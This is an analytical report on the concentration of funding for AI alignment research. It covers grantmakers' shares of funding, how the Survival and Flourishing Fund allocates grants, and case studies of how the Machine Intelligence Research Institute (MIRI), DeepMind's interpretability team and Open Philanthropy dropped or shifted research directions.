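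It seems to have mattered more whether someone had to make a decision when the review arrived. The 1988 review of remote viewing was not tied to any decision about the programme's budget, and the programme survived it. The 1995 review reached much the same conclusion about the programme's usefulness, but it arrived just as the CIA was deciding whether to take the programme over. ALPAC reported to agencies that were trying to coordinate their spending. Carnegie's 1935 committee faced no such deadline. This pattern rests on only a handful of cases, though.

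Each delay in the table runs from an early point when there was good evidence against the direction to the end of its main support. Different starting dates would change several of the delays.

| Case | Patrons | Delay | What ended support | Has the verdict held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenics Record Office | Carnegie, after earlier private donors | 4.5 years after the 1935 review; 26 after the first detailed critique | Critical reviews, staff changes and political embarrassment | Yes |
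| Toyota's cold fusion laboratory | One company for the laboratory, several patrons for the subject | About 9 years after the 1989 US panel | The laboratory closed in 1998 without convincing other scientists | Yes, so far |
| Princeton laboratory | A few private donors | 7 years after the failed replication | The founder closed it | Yes |
| Malaria treatment for infants | One very large foundation, plus others | None; the work continued | Support did not end, and the WHO endorsed the treatment | The early doubts did not hold |
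| Machine translation | Three US agencies acting together | About 4 years | Disappointing results, then the ALPAC report | Yes for the systems of the 1960s, no for the field |
| Psychic intelligence | Several US agencies, with money from Congress | 7 years after the 1988 review | A change of sponsor and an outside evaluation | Yes on usefulness for spying |
| Prayer for heart patients | One foundation for the trial | None; the patron paid for the test | The trial finished and found no benefit | Yes, though it could have missed a small effect |
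| Google's cold fusion tests | One company | None; the project re-examined an earlier rejection | No evidence of the effect to report in 2019 | Yes, with some conditions still untested |
| Neural networks | CIFAR, plus ordinary research grants | None; the work continued | Support did not end | The sceptics' verdict did not hold |
| Amyloid hypothesis | Public agencies, charities and many companies | Disputed; 10 years from the failures of 2012 to the first clear benefit | Support has not ended | Disputed |

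## How concentrated the funding of alignment research is

The implications of the historical cases for alignment research depend on how many independent funders the field has. Alignment research is the technical part of AI safety, which also covers policy, security and the training of new researchers. Alignment research includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and control (keeping AI systems safe even if they try to evade their safeguards). Most funders publish one figure for AI safety as a whole, so concentration is easier to measure there than in alignment alone.

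Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given about $336 million to AI safety by 2024, including about $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $30 million in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants, gave about $4 million. Open Philanthropy gave 57% of the three funders' total that year, and the effective number of funders was about 2.1. This number is slightly too high, because about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy.

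These older figures cannot be combined with recent ones to show a trend. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 alone. That is half of the $336 million, so the older count probably used a narrower definition.

### Concentration in 2025 and 2026

The fullest recent list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars. Many are estimates, and a dash means the list has no figure.

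| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
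| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient gave 72% of the 2025 total. The concentration index was 0.54, equivalent to about 1.85 equal funders. In 2026 Coefficient's giving should more than double, but its share should fall to 54% because several other funders are growing faster and the OpenAI Foundation is starting to give. The index should fall to 0.33, equivalent to about 3.0 equal funders.

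Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is $351 million. Manifund's figure is higher because it combines two Coefficient funds, one of which probably pays for some work outside AI safety. Using $351 million lowers Coefficient's share to 69% and raises the effective number of funders to 2.0. The 2025 figure for Astralis is missing, but Astralis gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $30 million of that fell in 2025, including it would also lower Coefficient's share to 69%, even with Manifund's higher figure for Coefficient.

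The 2026 figure for Coefficient Giving may be too low. In the spring, Coefficient expected to allocate about $1 billion across AI safety and biological risks. By September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI work, not counting more than $150 million for biosecurity. It committed $352 million to AI work in August alone.

The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is much less certain. The foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a category that includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants. If the foundation is excluded, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total is 62% and the effective number of funders is about 2.4. Much of the apparent fall in concentration therefore depends on grants that outsiders cannot yet examine.

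Manifund also warns that some money appears in more than one row. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. A funder may also count the whole of a large multi-year grant in the year it makes the commitment, so Coefficient's share of the money researchers spend in a given year could be higher or lower than its share of commitments.

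Coefficient's share of funding for alignment research alone can be roughly estimated. Its technical safety team made more than $140 million in grants in 2025, while the other funders in the table gave about $157 million for all kinds of AI safety work. To match Coefficient, they would have had to spend nearly 90% of that on technical research. If they spent a third, Coefficient's share of technical funding was about 73%.

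### Small projects and large ones

A researcher who needs $50,000 has many more possible funders than an organisation that needs $20 million. Manifund funded 144 projects in 2025, at an average of about $41,000. SFF recommended 88 grants averaging about $390,000, and the largest was about $2 million. Coefficient's 232 listed grants averaged about $1.8 million. BlueDot had made hardly any grants before 2026 but had made 1,276 by November, most of them very small.

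Large organisations have few alternatives to Coefficient. Macroscopic makes grants of up to $15 million, but Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is more than the other funders in the table gave in total in 2025. Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies control. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

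A long list of supporters can hide an organisation's dependence on one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five main supporters of FAR.AI, an alignment research organisation, in 2025, including Coefficient. According to a copy of the grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026), Coefficient's grant was $28.7 million over three years. If the announced total includes that whole grant, Coefficient supplied up to 96% of the money. One of the other four supporters, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is also a Coefficient grantee.

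Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A small funder can therefore have more influence than its share of the funding suggests. If an organisation accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another funder lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. If the other funder leaves, the organisation may lose both dollars.

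How funders find projects also limits researchers' options. The six funders in the table that take general applications account for about 8% of expected giving in 2026. Coefficient mostly finds projects through its own research, although it has some open calls and one of its teams accepts general applications. EA Funds, which runs the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that open applications bring in good projects that no grantmaker would have thought to ask for.

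### Whose money and whose judgement

The table groups the money by who distributes it, and the distributor is sometimes not the donor. Moskovitz provides $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn provides the rest. Moskovitz also planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking programme that expects to distribute about $45 million in that round. Adding these sums to Coefficient's total raises the largest share of 2026 giving from 54% to only 56%.

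The change is much bigger for SFF, because 46% of its main 2026 round comes from Moskovitz's fortune, which also supplies most of Coefficient's money. SFF had used more than one funder before, as its late-2023 round included money from the Future of Life Institute. But if Moskovitz now lost interest in AI safety or lost much of his wealth, SFF might have less to give to a group that Coefficient dropped.

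Coefficient Giving also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Coefficient also advises more than 20 people who give significant sums to AI safety. These donors diversify the sources of money, but they add little independent judgement if they follow Coefficient's recommendations.

Concentration is better measured by the source of the money when the risk is that one donor stops giving, and by who chooses the grants when the risk is that one organisation misjudges a research direction. Moskovitz's gifts through SFF reduce the risk of misjudgement but leave the field just as exposed to a change in his plans.

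Individual grantmakers at Coefficient have a lot of discretion. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, which is close to SFF's total for 2025. Coefficient's grantmakers may well disagree with each other about a direction, but they share an employer and a main donor, Good Ventures, which chooses not to fund some work that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding.

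Coefficient acknowledged the risk in its 2025 appeal for more funders, where it described itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and said others could correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that technical safety work was becoming more valuable. It was glad that AISTOF, which has about one full-time member of staff, had already been funding some of that work independently. A small funder with different judgement can therefore be useful even when it hardly affects the concentration index.

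### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its decisions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several outside evaluators, called recommenders, how one or two donors should spend their money. Each recommender estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, then revises those estimates after discussion. An algorithm goes through the recommenders in turn, each time allocating some money to the applicant for which that recommender rates the next dollar most valuable (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The donor decides how much to defer to each recommender.

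When recommenders take turns funding projects, an unpopular direction has a chance if it has one strong supporter. Suppose one recommender scores project X at 9 and project Y at 5, while another scores X at 0 and Y at 5. Averaging the scores would fund Y first, but if they take turns, the first recommender funds X and the second funds Y. SFF also includes a simulated recommender that uses everyone's average scores, so projects with broad, moderate support can receive money too.

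The results in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) suggest that the recommenders' opinions differed. Twelve recommenders worked in three groups: a main group and two smaller ones concerned with freedom and fairness. Of the 88 recommended grants, 33 had support from only one group and nine had support from all three, not counting a simulated average recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, received $1.56 million from the freedom group, $46,000 from the main group and nothing from the fairness group or the simulated recommender. FAR.AI received $676,000 from the simulated recommender but only $243,000 from the three groups combined.

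SFF's process resembles Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which one evaluator's approval is enough for a project to go ahead. It should therefore lose fewer good directions than a committee that requires agreement, but continue more weak ones. Unlike ARPA-E's programme directors, SFF's recommenders have no role in managing projects once a grant begins, so the process has no comparable check at that stage.

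The donors still have the final say. In 2025 Tallinn could adjust the amounts at the end. In 2026 the freedom group accounted for $31.22 million, nearly half the total, although SFF had expected between $2 million and $4 million. SFF's chief executive admitted that some applications recommended by evaluators had not gone forward. In October SFF withdrew one researcher's recommended grant because of his public statements. The evaluators therefore add independent opinions about which projects are good, but they cannot guarantee funding.

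SFF's response to the problems of 2026 included a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on disputed grants. SFF has named four of them, and three (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were on its own list of recommended grants in 2025. The panel cannot block a grant, but this overlap resembles the shortage of independent reviewers that Arata Kochi complained about in malaria research.

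### Speculation grants and regranting

SFF's full process takes months, so it also lets about 40 people, called speculators, make faster grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. An applicant who wins one of these grants is guaranteed consideration in the next full round. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one, so the speculators largely determine which applications the recommenders see.

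Speculators and the recommenders in the later round sometimes disagree. In 2025 speculators gave the Center for AI Safety about $434,000, but the recommenders later recommended only $289,000. Across all such cases, speculators gave $0.59 million more than the recommenders thought worthwhile, a small sum compared with the $6.15 million of speculation grants that the recommenders endorsed. But a speculation grant can still give a researcher whom the recommenders would have refused enough money to produce some evidence.

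Manifund uses a similar form of regranting, in which the regrantors publish their decisions. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a fund that mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within about a week. Lightcone Commons also gives selected people budgets for immediate grants. The first money that the next round allocates to the same projects goes to repaying those grants.

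Regranting has little effect on concentration across the field because the sums are small. SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund together account for about 6% of expected giving in 2026. Even if hundreds of independent people decided how to spend that money, the effective number of funders would still be about 3.0. But for an individual researcher with a cheap project, 40 speculators are a real alternative if one funder refuses. Regranting therefore does more to help new directions start than to help large ones survive without Coefficient's funding.

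Some people also advise more than one of these funders. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, who were SFF recommenders in 2025, are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin, who heads the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, is also an evaluator there. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), published for other donors, may save them work but also leads them towards the same projects.

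Nobody seems to have measured how closely these funders' judgements agree. If the correlation between any two funders' mistakes were 0.3, the index for 2026 would rise from 0.33 to 0.53 under the earlier formula. Thirteen funders would then provide about as much protection against a shared mistake as 1.9 equal, independent ones. But SFF's results show that overlapping evaluators may still disagree.

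### Companies and governments

AI companies pay for a lot of alignment research that philanthropic totals leave out. A rough estimate for 2023, based on team sizes and salaries, put safety spending at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, at about $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding this to the spending of the three philanthropic funders that year would reduce Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 41%. The companies are much larger now, so the estimate is a poor guide to their present spending.

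Governments and companies also fund outside researchers. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, or about $36 million at $1.33 to the pound. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, so the philanthropic total already includes part of this money. In October 2026 Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing resources over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. In the United States, two government agencies run AI Forge, which supports university research on interpretability and control. Its next awards will be about $1.5 million each.

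The table adds these sources to the expected total for 2026. It includes the whole UK fund as one year's spending, a fifth of Nvidia's commitment and an assumed 20 AI Forge awards. The last row uses an invented figure of $300 million a year for safety research spending at each of three AI companies, to show how much company spending could matter.

| What the total includes | Coefficient's share | Effective number of funders |
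|---|---|---|
| The philanthropic funders listed earlier | 54% | 3.0 |
| The UK, Nvidia and AI Forge money as well | 51% | 3.4 |
| Three companies' safety teams as well | 35% | 5.9 |

Government programmes reduce the concentration of funding only slightly, and they are not always independent of philanthropy. When the US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. Company spending could reduce the concentration far more. Companies can test a direction on their own models and abandon it without consulting any foundation, so the field has a source of judgement that is not reflected in figures on philanthropic funding.

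A company's internal budget is a poor substitute for a second grantmaker, because a researcher who loses a Coefficient grant can use that budget only by getting a job at the company and working on something it wants. That may suit someone who studies how to supervise the company's products, but it is less likely to help a group that studies abstract theory or investigates the company's conduct. For such researchers, Coefficient's share of philanthropic funding is a more useful measure of dependence than its share of all funding.

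The next large change may come from shareholders in AI companies. Smith reports an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the main channels for it. The effect on concentration would depend on who chose the grants. If new donors added $1 billion a year to AI safety funding and gave it all through Coefficient, its share of the philanthropic total would rise from 54% to 70%, and the effective number of funders would fall to 2.0. If they divided the money equally among ten new independent funders, Coefficient's share would fall to 35% and the effective number would rise to 6.6.

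## How alignment directions have been dropped, and what dependent researchers report

Few alignment directions have a public record of who first judged them weak, who was funding them at the time, and how long people and money took to move elsewhere. The fullest record concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's largest funder published doubts about its research in 2016, and in 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that their main programme had largely failed.

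### A grant despite strong reservations

MIRI had changed course more than once before it had a large institutional funder. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", a mathematical programme about how highly capable agents should reason. One problem it studied was how an agent could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

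Open Philanthropy reviewed this work in 2016. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for the review. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) shared the reading, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

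With one clear exception, the reviewers found the agent foundations work technically difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output with what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that agent foundations had little potential compared with other research it might support.

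Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. It was unsure of its verdict because few people were qualified to judge the work, and it wanted more variety in the field's approaches. It also valued MIRI's early writing on alignment and wanted to compensate its staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment after two years and said it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant without a stronger case for the research.

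MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work with its staff. If MIRI was right, the reviews would have looked much the same for a good direction and a weak one. Open Philanthropy knew of the prediction but saw no better way to measure progress.

In 2016 MIRI did not yet depend on Open Philanthropy. It expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other sources that year, so the grant would make up 20% to 24% of its income. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it had also just received $300,000 from an individual donor. Open Philanthropy's support grew quickly over the next four years.

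| Grant | Amount | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.5 million for one year | Doubts about the research, outweighed by other benefits |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive review of one result |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | A committee's combined judgements |
| April 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | A committee's combined judgements |

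The positive review came from a machine learning researcher whom at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017) that its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but that it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made several other grants in the field.

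One enthusiastic review should count for less the more experts the funder asked. Suppose a direction has a 5% chance of being valuable, and an expert would be enthusiastic about a valuable direction 60% of the time and about a worthless one 10% of the time. If the funder asks one expert and she is enthusiastic, the chance that the direction is valuable rises to 24%. If it asks ten and learns only that at least one was enthusiastic, the chance rises to only about 7%, because at least one expert in ten will usually like even a worthless direction.

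In Open Philanthropy's defense, it changed its mind in response to a 2017 review that drew partly on new evidence. The result that impressed the 2017 reviewer, on "logical induction", had not been written up when Open Philanthropy commissioned its outside reviews in 2016, so none of them covered it.

The later increases are harder to explain. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and had let a committee set the amount. It did not mention the deeper reassessment it had planned. It gave the same short explanation for the largest grant, in 2020. The four grants totaled about $14.6 million.

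### A programme that its own leaders gave up

MIRI had meanwhile moved most of its effort to a different direction. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems built with ordinary machine learning. It kept most of the work secret by default. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had ever received. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of its budget in 2020 and 2021. Eight months later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "at this point, largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed, but he thought progress was too slow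 given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others began new experiments.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review covered agent foundations, a different programme from the one that failed, so this failure does not show that Open Philanthropy was right. MIRI moved its main effort away from agent foundations within about a year of the review, though it still supported that work on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. The review may not have caused the move, because MIRI had already announced a second research programme, based on machine learning, before Open Philanthropy made its first grant.

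MIRI's secrecy made its research hard for outsiders to judge, so almost no one except the researchers themselves could tell that the 2017 programme was failing. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) complained that MIRI had withheld most of its work, and asked for a list of its outputs and what they had cost. A second large funder would have had the same difficulty unless MIRI had shown it the research privately.

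In Huang and Xu's model, a researcher with a single funder keeps quiet about a bad project because she expects the funder to rescue it. MIRI announced that its 2017 programme had failed when its largest grant still had about 16 months to run. MIRI risked less than that researcher because the grant, from Open Philanthropy, was for general support, so it could spend the money on other work. If the grant had paid only for the 2017 programme, MIRI would have had a stronger reason to keep calling it promising.

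Open Philanthropy's money made the programme much larger. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and more than $7.4 million in 2020. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy (69% of its support), $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and about $1.1 million from others. SFF and the others together gave about $2 million, roughly what MIRI had expected to raise without Open Philanthropy in 2016. They might have kept a smaller programme going for just as long.

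MIRI took longer to find a new focus than to move away from alignment research. MIRI (2024) reports that it began to scale back this research in late 2020 and 2021 and moved into communications and governance in 2023. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One person at MIRI dissented, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

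Large grants paid for this search. MIRI's yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, and it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) says that support received in 2020 and 2021 let MIRI go six years without needing a fundraiser. The reserves gave its leaders time to think but also removed the pressure to justify a new plan to donors quickly.

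MIRI did not know whether its earlier funders would back its new strategy. Its 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, well short of the $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor in early 2026. Moskovitz supplied about 61% of the $16.3 million total, so MIRI again relied heavily on the fortune behind Open Philanthropy, even though it had left its old research direction.

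### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction faster. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild those numbers from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could recognise, and so let them read what a model was representing.

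In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Nanda (2024) described the team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. About a year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving this research lower priority.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so the team tested whether sparse autoencoders could do a useful task at least as well as a simpler method. The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants to do harm, including prompts that use a "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's safeguards.

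The simpler method was a linear probe. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each of the model's internal numbers, then classifies a prompt by their weighted sum. The team used 4,046 prompts for training. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do better on this test because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

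Even on the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. A detector using one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

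Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the numbers that the sparse autoencoders had rebuilt. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored about 0.95, which was 0.048 lower than probes trained on the model's own numbers. They ordered about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the other probes. The sparse autoencoders apparently discarded information that the task needed.

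They did help the team find a flaw in its data. One feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this clue before the main comparison, and removing it probably helped the linear probe too.

The experiment did not settle whether the method was flawed, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect sparse autoencoder could lose to a linear probe. Smith and colleagues wrote that their result alone would not have made them change direction. Negative results from other groups on related tasks also influenced them, as did the difficulty of finding convincing cases where the method beat simpler ones.

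One of those results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared detectors on many datasets and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders. The researchers had been more hopeful in an earlier post, and in their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the new results "substantially more negative". The two studies were not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But they had put a lot of work into the method, so they had little reason to want it to fail.

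Other researchers disputed how much the results mattered. One argument in the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* was that they are weak evidence about the main use of sparse autoencoders, which is discovering features that nobody knew to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what a researcher has already thought of. Smith and colleagues noted that Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology.

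The team moved its attention to other subjects, such as comparing different versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It still considered sparse autoencoders useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and said it might return to them if someone solved their main problems. It speculated that the interpretability community had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders. However, one team's decision does not show how quickly the rest of the community moved.

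Google was the team's only employer, so the team depended on a single payer at least as much as MIRI did. The speed of the team's decision therefore had little to do with having a choice of funders. The researchers could change methods while keeping their salaries and much of their expertise, and they could test their existing method against an alternative that was easy to run. MIRI could also change methods, but it had no comparable test.

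That kind of test may be uncommon even when possible. In early 2025 *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted surprisingly few negative results on whether sparse autoencoders helped with practical tasks, although many groups were working on them. A field can therefore spend heavily on a method before anyone publishes a demanding comparison, regardless of who funds the work.

### Evaluations and Open Philanthropy's technical grants

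Open Philanthropy's grants to outside researchers are a case where the funder made the choice. In late 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year in the funder's public database. About 68% of the money ($19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do or how they behave. Grants for everything else had apparently fallen sharply.

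| Year | Technical grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024, projected | $10.8 million |

The writer worried that evaluations would show how and when dangerous systems emerge without preventing anyone from building them. Supporters reply that companies and governments may pay for safeguards if they see clear evidence of what a model can do. Grant records cannot settle this disagreement, because that would require tracing whether specific test results changed decisions.

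The percentages are also rough, because the writer classified most grants by name alone and the public database can leave out large ones. Manifund notes, for example, that the database omits the $160 million grant to Resolution. The $19 million for evaluations is only 11% of the $168 million that Coefficient later reported for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, although the larger total may include other evaluation grants. The fall after 2022 could also partly reflect multi-year grants that the database lists under a single year.

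Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals. Open Philanthropy had observed that researchers disagreed about how capable language models could become, but that they increasingly agreed existing benchmarks could not settle the question. The high share for evaluations in 2024 may therefore reflect the timing of that call more than a judgement that interpretability or other directions had become weak. If the field had a dozen funders of similar size, one call would have changed its total funding much less.

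Open Philanthropy kept funding evaluations despite the criticism. A later call for applicants, *Evals projects I'd like to see*, suggested studying what information outside evaluators need and how they could test companies' models securely. But in 2025 Open Philanthropy broadened its technical funding by asking for proposals in 21 research areas, so if its funding was too narrow in 2024, that did not last long.

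The 2025 call also showed how quickly such a funder can steer researchers away from a subject. Open Philanthropy (2025) marked its favourite areas and those where it would set a high bar, and encouraged applicants to avoid the second group. If one funder supplies about 70% of the money, as Coefficient may have done for technical research in 2025, many people have a strong reason to change subject before they apply. Both weak and good directions could then shrink within months, with no rejected proposals to show what had happened.

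### How long people and money took to move

Agent foundations and MIRI's 2017 programme need separate rows below, because different people judged them and MIRI treated them differently.

| Direction | Who first publicly judged it weak | Main payer at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Open Philanthropy and its advisers, 2016 | Many donors, then increasingly Open Philanthropy | MIRI moved its main effort elsewhere in 2017 but kept some of the work going |
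| MIRI's 2017 programme | MIRI's own leaders, 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI began moving staff at once and adopted a new strategy in 2023 |
| Sparse autoencoders | The researchers using them, 2025 | Google, for the DeepMind team | The team lowered their priority at once |
| Evaluations | An outside critic, 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Funding continued alongside a wider range of topics |

These cases do not show whether a dominant funder delays or speeds up the abandonment of weak directions. There are only four, from three organisations, and nobody has shown that agent foundations or evaluations were weak. None can be compared with a closely similar direction that had several equal funders.

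Agent foundations is the direction whose abandonment a funder is most likely to have delayed, because Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI after judging the research unpromising. But MIRI soon changed its main programme, and Open Philanthropy had reasons for the grants besides the research. MIRI's 2017 programme lasted nearly four years before its leaders gave up on it. That may be slow for a theoretical project, or it may be about as long as a fair trial takes.

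In the MIRI and DeepMind cases, the researchers themselves decided to stop, and their funding did not depend on continuing the same work. This suggests that researchers can drop a direction more easily when grants support people or organisations rather than particular projects. But general support could also protect a direction that its researchers still believe in, because their organisation can continue the work for as long as its reserves last.

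### What grantees, critics and funders report

A grantee's willingness to criticise its field is better evidence if the grantee has something to lose. In the 2020 statement that announced its own failure, MIRI also wrote that its leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals they had seen. MIRI was then getting most of its money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded other alignment research, so dependence had not stopped it from criticising the field. Its account of its own failure is also credible, because it knew its unpublished work better than anyone and had little to gain by inventing a failure.

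But MIRI is a poor guide to how other grantees behave. Open Philanthropy complained in 2016 that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, so it may have been unusually willing to give offence. It also already had a two-year grant, whereas a researcher whose only grant ends in three months takes a much bigger risk by criticising a direction the funder likes. Researchers who decide to keep quiet leave no statement to quote, so public testimony will make a field look more outspoken than it is.

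Pressure to keep quiet can also come from colleagues. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk, for fear of being associated with it. It could know this from talking to many researchers, but it was also explaining why it had given MIRI a smaller grant. If it was right, worry about reputation was keeping some researchers out of the field before a dominant funder had much influence there.

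Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI was unusually open about a grantee's weaknesses. Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of three papers without naming the reviewers, so they could criticise the work with less risk to themselves. MIRI's staff read Open Philanthropy's account before publication, which let them correct mistakes but could also have let them press for gentler wording. The published criticism was still severe. This is good evidence that a large funder can pay for independent criticism, though the short explanations for the 2019 and 2020 grants suggest that Open Philanthropy did not always publish as much.

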